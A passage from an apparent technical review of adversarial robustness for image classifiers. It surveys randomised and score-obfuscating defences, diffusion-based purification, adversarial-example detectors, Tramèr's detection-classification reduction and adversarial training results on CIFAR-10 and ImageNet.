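The failures so far involve particular random defences. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that randomness should help in principle. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to perturb the images. The attacker receives a small penalty for each image perturbed, or for the size of the perturbation.

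With that penalty, the attacker's best plan is to move only the images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs. The attacker pushes every cat near the boundary over to the dog side, leaving a strip on the cat side with no cats in it. Even a few dogs in that strip now make "dog" the better answer there, so the defender should move the boundary. That gives the attacker a new strip to empty. Pinot and colleagues prove that this cycle never settles while both sides make deterministic choices, so no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every possible attack.

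They then show that for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture with a better worst-case guarantee. The defender keeps several classifiers and draws one at random for each query. For example, suppose perturbation A fools only the first of two classifiers, perturbation B fools only the second, and no perturbation within the budget fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier the defender always uses can fool it every time, but if the defender chooses by coin toss for each query, either perturbation works only half the time.

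The benefit disappears if one perturbation fools both classifiers, which is common because adversarial examples transfer between models. So the argument depends on finding classifiers with different weaknesses. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10 and reported 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, and 53% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gain of 18 percentage points.

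These are their own tests, and mixtures are awkward to attack with averaged gradients. In the example above, one classifier's gradient leads towards A and the other's towards B. The two may partly cancel, so the attack can stall at a point that fools neither classifier. An attacker who ignored the second classifier and sent A would succeed half the time. An evaluation of a mixture therefore needs both EOT and attacks on its individual classifiers.

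Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, extended the theory by letting the attacker randomise too. In the same example, an attacker who always sends A loses to a defender who always uses the second classifier, so being predictable is a weakness for both sides. Meunier and colleagues show that when both sides can randomise, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its plan. They also give algorithms for learning a near-optimal mixture for the defender.

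This is a stronger argument for randomness than the one for random padding, but it concerns the average result of a single try. In the coin-toss example, an attacker who can submit A five times, with a new toss each time, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The theory is therefore compatible with the calculation by Lucas and colleagues, and which matters more depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

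### Disturbing the scores

Randomness looks more promising against an attacker who can only query the model. A score-based attack usually watches the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. Square Attack changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if the margin falls. Other attacks estimate a gradient by comparing the margin $m(x)$ at nearby points:

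$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + \mu u_i) - m(x)}{\mu} \, u_i$$

Here the $u_i$ are random directions and $\mu$ is a small step. Dividing by $\mu$ magnifies any noise in the scores. With $\mu = 0.001$, an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 10. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries.

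Noise can also change the answers that honest users receive. Chen and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with a deterministic defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which alters the reported margin but not the label. Its first version divides the margin into intervals and reverses the order of the values within each one. With intervals of length 6, for example, a true margin of 4 is reported as 2, and 2 as 4. An attacker who keeps changes that lower the reported margin therefore moves away from the decision boundary.

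An attacker can counter this by trying to raise the reported margin instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried an attack that switches direction whenever it stalls. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, AAA kept 79.9% accuracy under the standard Square Attack and 17.5% under the switching one. The accuracy of a second version of AAA, with a wavy curve meant to stop attacks in both directions, fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

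Fu and colleagues designed their own defence to mislead an attacker in both directions at once. Let $b$ be the true margin rounded down to a multiple of $\tau$, and let $r$ be the remainder. The defence reports one of two values:

$$m_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)r, \qquad m_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - hr$$

The choice between them alternates over narrow stripes of $r$. With their settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the reported margin jumps around as the attack makes progress:

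| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.1 | 0.87 |
| 2.5 | 3.55 |
| 2.3 | 1.11 |

An attacker who gets from 3.9 to 3.1 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. Every better image in the same interval then appears worse, so the attack is stuck unless it finds one good enough to reach the next interval.

They evaluated the defence on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the direction-switching attack, they tried two others that sometimes accept a worse image to escape such traps. The more effective was simulated annealing, which accepts worse images less often as the attack goes on. The table gives accuracy under the standard attack and under annealing.

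| Network | Undefended, standard | Undefended, annealing | Defended, standard | Defended, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Fu and colleagues treat the last column as the worst case for their defence, and its results are better than the worst cases they found for AAA and for random noise. But annealing is a poor attack that leaves even the undefended networks with 58% to 78% accuracy, so the defended networks' slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence of how they would hold up against a good adaptive attack.

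A better attack seems to be available. With the settings above, the high value is at least 1.8 above $b$ and the low value is at most 1.8 above it. Both stay within the original interval, so the attacker can also work out $b$ from the reported margin. An attacker who sees 0.87 knows that it is a low value and that the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.87)/0.3 = 3.1$. A reported 3.55 gives $(3.55 - 1.8)/0.7 = 2.5$. One query is enough to recover the true margin, and the stripes make no difference. The attacker could then run the standard Square Attack on the recovered margins, as if there were no defence. Recovering them requires knowing $\tau$ and $h$, or estimating them from the scores, and Fu and colleagues did not test any tactic that tries this.

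Fu and colleagues chose the deterministic version of their defence because a random version, which picks the high or low value by chance, is open to attack. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then follow the higher one, which rises and falls with the true margin. With equal odds, seeing both values takes three queries on average, though Fu and colleagues give five.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also reject randomness, because an attacker can average it away. Their defence chooses the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points as far as possible from the true one. It solves

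$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \langle \nabla_x m(x), \nabla_x \tilde{m}(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{y} - y\|_1 \le \xi$$

where $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the true and reported probabilities and $m$ and $\tilde{m}$ are the corresponding margins. An exact solution is out of reach, so the defence uses an approximation based on the network's derivatives, and then corrects the result if the predicted label has changed. This adds about 15% to the running time.

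With 1,000 queries per image, the $L_\infty$ Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 30.71% against a defended one. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the defence reduced the success rate from 97.90% to 33.83%. However, the defence makes confidence scores less accurate. On ImageNet, the reported probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.28 for AAA.

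In attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the inferred gradient was off by about 25° to 28° on average, which is less than the name of the defence might suggest. A small step in a direction 28° off still achieves 88% of the best possible reduction. With the same error, an attack that proposes small random changes makes the wrong decision about 16% of the time. Both effects hinder the attack, but neither looks large enough to explain such a fall in success, so something else in the altered scores is probably hindering it as well.

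Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. EOT, which averages ten answers, succeeded 24.04% of the time, and Pendulum, which reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded 30.12%. Neither is well suited to this defence. A deterministic system returns the same answer to a repeated query, so averaging doesn't help, and Pendulum exploits the kind of reversals that AAA creates. Both rates are below the 33.83% for the ordinary $L_\infty$ attack, although the adaptive tests may have used a different distance. An attack built for gradient confusion would try to estimate the distortion and undo it.

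The teams that invented the two 2026 defences tested them themselves. AAA has been tested harder, because both teams attacked it as a competing defence. Pendulum raised the success rate against AAA from 26.74% under the ordinary $L_\infty$ attack to 40.53%, which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found by switching direction.

Even if the new defences survive similar scrutiny, they protect only against attackers who rely on the scores. Neither changes the predicted label, so attacks that use only labels work as well as before, and so do adversarial examples transferred from another model. An operator whose users don't need scores could get at least as much protection by not returning them.

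## Can adversarial inputs be cleaned or detected before classification?

Purification uses a generative model trained on clean images to remove adversarial perturbations before classification. The defender replaces each input with a similar image that is more probable under the model, then classifies the replacement. Because the model is trained without adversarial examples, the protection should not depend on the attack. A detector leaves the image unchanged and is meant to identify adversarial examples so that the system can refuse to label them.

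### Projection onto natural images

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two purification defences from 2018, are based on the assumption that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, known as a manifold, and that adversarial examples lie off it. If so, moving an image back to the nearest point on the manifold should remove the perturbation.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, measures how natural an image is with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

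$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An ideal purifier would return the most probable image within a set distance of the incoming one. There are too many candidate images to check, so PixelDefend goes through the pixel values in order and picks the most probable level for each within the limit. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, with an otherwise undefended classifier. They dismissed an attack on the whole system on the grounds that the computation is so long that its gradients vanish and take too much work to compute.

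Athalye and colleagues got around PixelDefend with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ that turns a random vector $z$ into an image of a digit. To clean an image $x$, the defender searches for the $z$ whose output $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, running many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. The defender then classifies $G(z)$. They attacked their own defence by differentiating through all of those steps. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation but fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. An attacker without a limit could submit a picture of a different digit, so the low success rate pointed to a fault in the gradients.

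Athalye and colleagues avoided the long computation by reparameterisation, the remedy for vanishing gradients described earlier. They searched over $z$ for an image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is small when the attack succeeds. Every candidate $G(z)$ is on the generator's manifold, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged, and the attacker only has to differentiate through the generator once. This attack worked for every image, with an average distortion only 1.46 times as large as on the undefended classifier.

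An adversarial example can lie on the manifold of natural images. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. All natural images have $v = 0$, and those with $u > 0$ are cats. An imperfect classifier outputs "cat" when $u + 10v > 0.9$, so it labels the cat at (1, 0) correctly. Lowering $v$ by slightly more than 0.01 changes the label, but the projection sets $v$ back to 0, which restores the correct label. Lowering $u$ by slightly more than 0.1 also changes the label, but the result is still a natural image of a cat, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the classifier gets it wrong. In this example, purification forces the attacker to make a change ten times as large, but the gain on MNIST was much smaller.

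However, the on-manifold images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its gradient descent often fails to find the exact $z$ that produced an image. The defence then moves the image to a different point, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time with perturbations of up to about 4 in $L_2$, nearly three times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier. Of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, this was the only one they broke just partially. But the remaining 55% accuracy depends on a flaw in the projection. A better search would bring the defence closer to the idealised version, which failed every time.

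### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which replaced these generators with a much better one. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at each step. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise $n$ to the incoming image,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; n$$

and then runs the model to remove it again. The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. The noise should drown the perturbation while the content of the image stays recognisable.

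In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the amount of noise added during purification on CIFAR-10. They found that clean accuracy fell steadily with more noise, while robust accuracy rose at first and declined after 200 of the 1,000 possible noising steps.

At 100 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is five times a perturbation of 8/255. The perturbation can still affect a classifier's score more than the noise does, because an attacker's changes add up while random changes mostly cancel out. In the linear classifier from the first section, noise of this size would typically move the score by 0.09, whereas the perturbation would still move it by 0.91. Most of the protection must therefore come from the denoising.

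The DiffPure paper reported that the method beat both adversarial training and earlier purifiers, but was too slow for real-time use and could not handle corruptions of an image's colours. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gives the original result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 70.64% robust accuracy, and lists several later evaluations with much lower figures. Some of the drop came from better gradients and some from a stricter test of the defence's randomness.

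### Errors in the gradient

Attacking DiffPure directly requires differentiating through dozens of runs of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results takes an impractical amount of memory. The DiffPure paper therefore used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards. The resulting gradients are exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver limits their accuracy.

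Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They ran PGD with 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws (EOT). They measured a robust accuracy of 46.84%, compared with the 74.38% they list for the adjoint method. The defence was the same, so the earlier figure had overstated its robustness by at least 27 percentage points. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with full gradients, which an attacker can obtain by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed. This is about one point lower than Lee and Kim's figure, so the shorter process had evidently weakened the attack very little.

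The type of attack also made a difference. AutoAttack is usually stronger than plain PGD, but it was weaker against DiffPure in Lee and Kim's tests, leaving it with 63.60% accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this weakness to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and the amount of randomness. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points out that DiffPure's inventors had found cases in which it was less effective than the standard version.

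BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was also a poor choice of attack. Lee and Kim compared it with direct gradients on four defences. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the input image to guide denoising, ADP is an earlier purifier of a similar kind, and DISCO predicts clean colour values without a diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | BPDA | Direct gradients |
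|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

A measurement by Liu and Wei probably explains the result for DiffPure. The simplest form of BPDA assumes that a purified image is almost the same as the input. Liu and Wei found that purification increased the average $L_2$ distance between adversarial images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. The identity function is therefore a bad approximation of a diffusion purifier. The measurement also contradicts the usual explanation of why DiffPure works, which is that it moves an adversarial image back towards the clean one.

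GDMP's guidance looked harmless only because the attack used to test it was weak. Guidance pulls the purified image towards the incoming one to preserve its content. With one similarity measure, it raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and hardly changed accuracy under BPDA (75.23% without guidance, 74.02% with it). But when the attack used direct gradients, guidance lowered accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, presumably because it preserves the perturbation along with the content.

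In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in code that was supposed to compute exact gradients. In some implementations, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random draws, or ignored the effect of the image on the guidance. The last error was especially serious for MimicDiffusion, because it starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. MimicDiffusion's inventors had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and reduced it to 25.78%, even when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

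Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to explain why purification fails. It states that an attack with accurate gradients effectively alters the diffusion model's weights, and so makes the model generate adversarial images. The weights do not literally change; the notation treats any influence of the input on the model as a change of weights. The theorem does establish that the purifier's output depends on an image the attacker controls, and that the attacker can use the gradient to steer that output. This usefully corrects the view of purification as a fixed filter, but it doesn't predict how successful an attack can be within a given budget.

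### How much robustness is left?

Once the gradient errors are corrected, the answer depends on how the evaluator treats randomness. DiffPure draws new noise for every query, but most evaluations purified the finished adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this hides the risk posed by an attacker who resubmits an image. They count an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right on all ten tries.

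Requiring a defence to label an image correctly on all ten tries is a strict criterion. In tests on unmodified images, DiffPure labelled 90.98% correctly on an average try, but only 76.56% correctly on all ten. The criterion therefore lowers measured accuracy by about 14 percentage points even without an attack.

The DiffHammer paper argues that EOT can mislead an attacker against diffusion-based purification, as it can with random mixtures of classifiers, because different noise draws may be vulnerable to different perturbations. DiffHammer estimates which draws belong to the largest group that a single perturbation can fool, gives their gradients more weight, and repeats the estimate after each step. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, 35.16% of images survived all ten tries with DiffHammer, compared with 41.02% with PGD and ordinary averaging.

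Kassis and colleagues doubt that the specialised attacks add anything once the gradients are computed correctly. They reran DiffHammer and DiffAttack with their own gradient code and compared them with standard AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy when the classifier must be right on all ten purified copies of an image, and when a majority vote over the copies decides.

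| Defence | Attack | All ten right | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under the majority vote, DiffHammer gained three images on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP, which supports the sceptics. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the "all ten" column to chance. That conclusion seems hasty for DiffPure, where AutoAttack and DiffHammer differ by 18 images out of 256. Searching for a group of vulnerable draws might well help an attacker who needs only one success, without helping one who has to win a majority vote.

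The first column roughly matches the situation of a login system that lets people try again. The second applies to a defender who can run ten purifications per image. In that case, the relevant upper bound for DiffPure is 38.28%, its lowest result in the column, which is well above zero but far below the original 70.64%.

Liu and Wei tried to separate DiffPure's real robustness from the effect of its randomness by fixing the noise. With fixed noise, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly different images from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. They attribute DiffPure's real robustness to this compression. With fresh noise for each image, the cloud expanded to 3.28, and the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the images did. They conclude that randomness causes gradient masking that EOT does not remove.

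They also cite an evaluation in which the attacker knew the noise in advance and DiffPure's robust accuracy was only 16.8%. White-box attackers do not normally know the noise, but the result suggests that compression alone protects rather few images. It acts mainly on perturbations that lead away from natural images and largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another. As with Defense-GAN, an attacker might therefore do better with changes that look natural.

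The low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues seems to work this way. It passes the image through smoothing filters whose weights it adjusts separately at every pixel, so neighbouring pixels change together. Noise masks these broad changes less easily than changes to single pixels. The attack keeps the image within a threshold on LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, rather than within an $L_\infty$ budget. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet with a vote over fewer copies.

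These results use a different threat model, so they do not refute a claim about robustness at 8/255. They are still relevant to DiffPure because its inventors had also claimed robustness to StAdv, another attack without a pixel budget. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help either, with accuracy of 0.78% under the low-frequency attack.

*TARO* (2026) reports that a newer version of DiffPure collapses in the same way, to 0.0% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, and presents a purifier that remains substantially more robust. The evidence for the new purifier comes only from its inventors' own test, as it did for DiffPure in 2022.

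Purification has mostly been less robust than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 66.01% accuracy under PGD for an adversarially trained network, against 46.84% for DiffPure with the same architecture and 55.82% for their own improved purifier. Purifying images before they reached an adversarially trained network cut its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. On ImageNet, purification compared better at first. At a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy of 38.71% was about the same as the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was higher. But Kassis and colleagues later measured between 30% and 33% with exact gradients and a majority vote, although they used other classifiers.

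### What a detector adds

When a classifier has a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. But the detector can also reject legitimate images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that checked 100,000 images at the rates reported for feature squeezing on MNIST would catch 98 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly reject about 5,000 legitimate ones.

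An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the objective. Let $d(x')$ be a score that is positive when the detector rejects $x'$, and let $f$ be the term from the Carlini–Wagner attack that is positive until the classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c_1 f(x') + c_2 \max(d(x'), 0)$$

Once the detector accepts the image, the last term disappears and the attacker can concentrate on the other two. If $d$ has no usable gradient, the attacker can apply BPDA to it.

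In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In a second paper that year, they broke MagNet, which combines detection with purification. Athalye and colleagues cite the second paper as evidence that a differentiable cleaning step often fails once the attacker follows the gradient through the whole system. The denoiser by Liao and colleagues failed under this kind of attack.

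Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, illustrates how a detector can seem to withstand an adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to study adversarial examples. It uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, where a network's internal responses define the distance:

$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

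The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 3 if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 4, and about 19 if they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. It is called dimensionality because neighbours at nearly equal distances are typical of spaces with many dimensions. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples had higher LID values than normal images, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their values at each layer.

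They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for a high LID, but its success rate was 0%. Athalye and colleagues noticed that this attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the total failure meant that the search was stuck. The LID formula is differentiable, but its gradient reflects only the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours. When the attack changes the image, other images become its nearest neighbours, and the gradient turns out to have pointed in the wrong direction.

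Athalye and colleagues did not need to fix the penalty. They ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples, which the classifier mislabels by a wide margin. Within a budget of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, these images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. (Their summary gives the accuracy as 5% at 0.031. A larger budget cannot weaken an optimal attack, so the two figures probably come from different runs.) High LID may therefore be a by-product of particular attacks and not a property of adversarial examples in general. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had never intended LID as a defence.

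Detection accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a different threat model, in which the attacker places a conspicuous printed patch on a person to hide them from an object detector. Many defences try to locate the patch and remove it. NAPGuard located patches most accurately of the methods tested, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected the object detectors best. NutNet's advantage was small on average (a mean precision of 76.5%, compared with 75.9% for NAPGuard) and larger in the worst case (55.8% compared with 46.9%).

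Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass these defences too, though those with complex or random models were relatively robust. Given what happened to DiffPure, that advantage is worth retesting with better gradients.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Florian Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, a detector that is robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half that size.

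Take a system that either labels an image or rejects it, and call it robust at distance $\varepsilon$ around a clean image $x$ if two things hold. It labels $x$ itself correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

1. Given an input $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the original system accepts.
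2. Output the label that the system gives to that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search must find an image the system accepts, because the system accepts $x$ itself, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search might find a different image first, but that image is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Since the system accepts it, its label is correct by assumption. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer in either case.

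The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input if the classifier gives different labels to two images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an input is within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image $x$. Their midpoint is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier gives the input the same label as the midpoint, so the input's label is also correct.

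This gives a quick check on claims about detectors. If a detector and classifier together truly have 80% robust accuracy at 8/255, a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. If that is far better than any directly trained classifier has achieved, the reported accuracy is more likely due to a weak attack than a breakthrough. The check does not apply to detectors that are claimed only to catch certain known attacks.

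The word "nearly" in the title covers both the halved budget and a more serious limitation, which is that the new classifier is too slow to run. At $\varepsilon/2 = 4/255$, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so the classifier would have to search around $10^{2931}$ images. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that an efficient one does. An efficient robust detector might therefore be possible even if an equally robust and efficient classifier is not.

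## Which defences have held up?

Adversarial training and certified defences have withstood the kind of attacks that broke the methods in the previous sections. Later attacks have barely lowered the accuracy that the inventors of adversarial training measured, although the method has no proof of robustness. Certified defences come with a proof that no attacker can break them within stated limits. Those limits are narrow, and both approaches reduce accuracy on clean images.

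### Training on the worst case

Most later work follows the recipe of Mądry and colleagues. They set out to solve the min–max problem from the section on gradient masking, which is to find the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss under the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. If that worst-case loss were tiny for an image, no allowed attack on the image could succeed. PGD supplies an estimate of the worst perturbation, and one round of training goes like this:

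1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD on each image to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 within 0.3.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on these adversarial images with respect to the weights, and update the weights to reduce it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new adversarial examples because the network has changed.

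Step 3 treats the adversarial images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A result called Danskin's theorem justifies this. If $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

When the weights change a little, the worst perturbation either stays at the edge of the budget or moves to a nearby point where the loss is almost the same. The defender can therefore treat the perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient. Danskin's theorem, which justifies this step, assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for a real network trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the adversarial loss on the training images fell steadily.

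The recipe depends on a strong attack in step 2. If that attack takes only one step, the network can learn to make it fail without becoming robust, as described in the section on gradient masking.

Adversarial training also needs a large network. A simple boundary can be enough to separate individual images, but a robust one has to go around a whole box of perturbed versions of each image. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks worked after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard network ten times wider. It classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

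The MNIST network trained in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" kept 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 percentage points, although the second attack used 50 times as many steps.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences and reported that adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Their attacks did not invalidate the original claim about it. The only other defence without obfuscated gradients, a variant called cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at the smaller budget of 0.015. None of the other CIFAR-10 defences kept more than 9% on its own.

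They concluded that the network was not just hiding its gradients because their optimisation attacks worked on some of the images, as one would expect if the gradients are informative and the network is partly robust. In the original tests, attacks with many steps were also more effective than attacks with one step, and direct attacks were more effective than transferred ones. Masked gradients often reverse one or both of these results.

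The 47% figure is an upper bound, like any measured accuracy, so the true figure may be lower, but an attempt to reduce the measured figure had failed.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, gives the best record of progress since then. An older copy of its CIFAR-10 table on Carlini's website shows a top score of 59.53% for 2019 and 71.07% for 2023, at a budget of 8/255. In April 2026 the top entry was a 2024 network with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first. The top score rose by almost 12 points in the four years to 2023, then by less than 3 points in the next three years.

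MeanSparse is an operation added to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With it, the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA cut this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% for the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench also records a fall, from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse. The apparent gain evidently came from gradient masking on top of ordinary adversarial training.

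*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The network is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, whereas the earlier leaders were WideResNets, which are convolutional networks. Its result would put it first, but RobustBench did not rank it first in April 2026, so the AutoAttack figure rests on the inventors' own test.

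On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255, and the best leaderboard figure was just under 60% in mid-2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested many of the listed networks on 1,000 images. Within one transformer family, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.6% as the network grew from 26 million to 104 million parameters. But a newer convolutional design reached 50.1% with only 29 million. (With 1,000 images the margin of error is about three points, so those two networks are effectively level.)

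### What raised it

New training methods seem to have contributed less than data and scale. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on one small network. On CIFAR-10, AWP, a method from 2020, reached 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.11% on clean images. RPAT, from 2025, did only slightly better, at 50.75% and 82.27%.

More data helps because adversarial training overfits badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a run with ten-step PGD in which robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, then declined as training continued. Stopping early avoids the decline, but researchers have improved robust accuracy more by generating millions of extra training images with a diffusion model.

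Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a transformer's training data. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, the transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training data was generated, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Transformers need a lot of data, so a convolutional network would probably gain less. After 2,000 epochs, a larger transformer had 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.31% for the smaller one. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs raised its accuracy to 74.97%.

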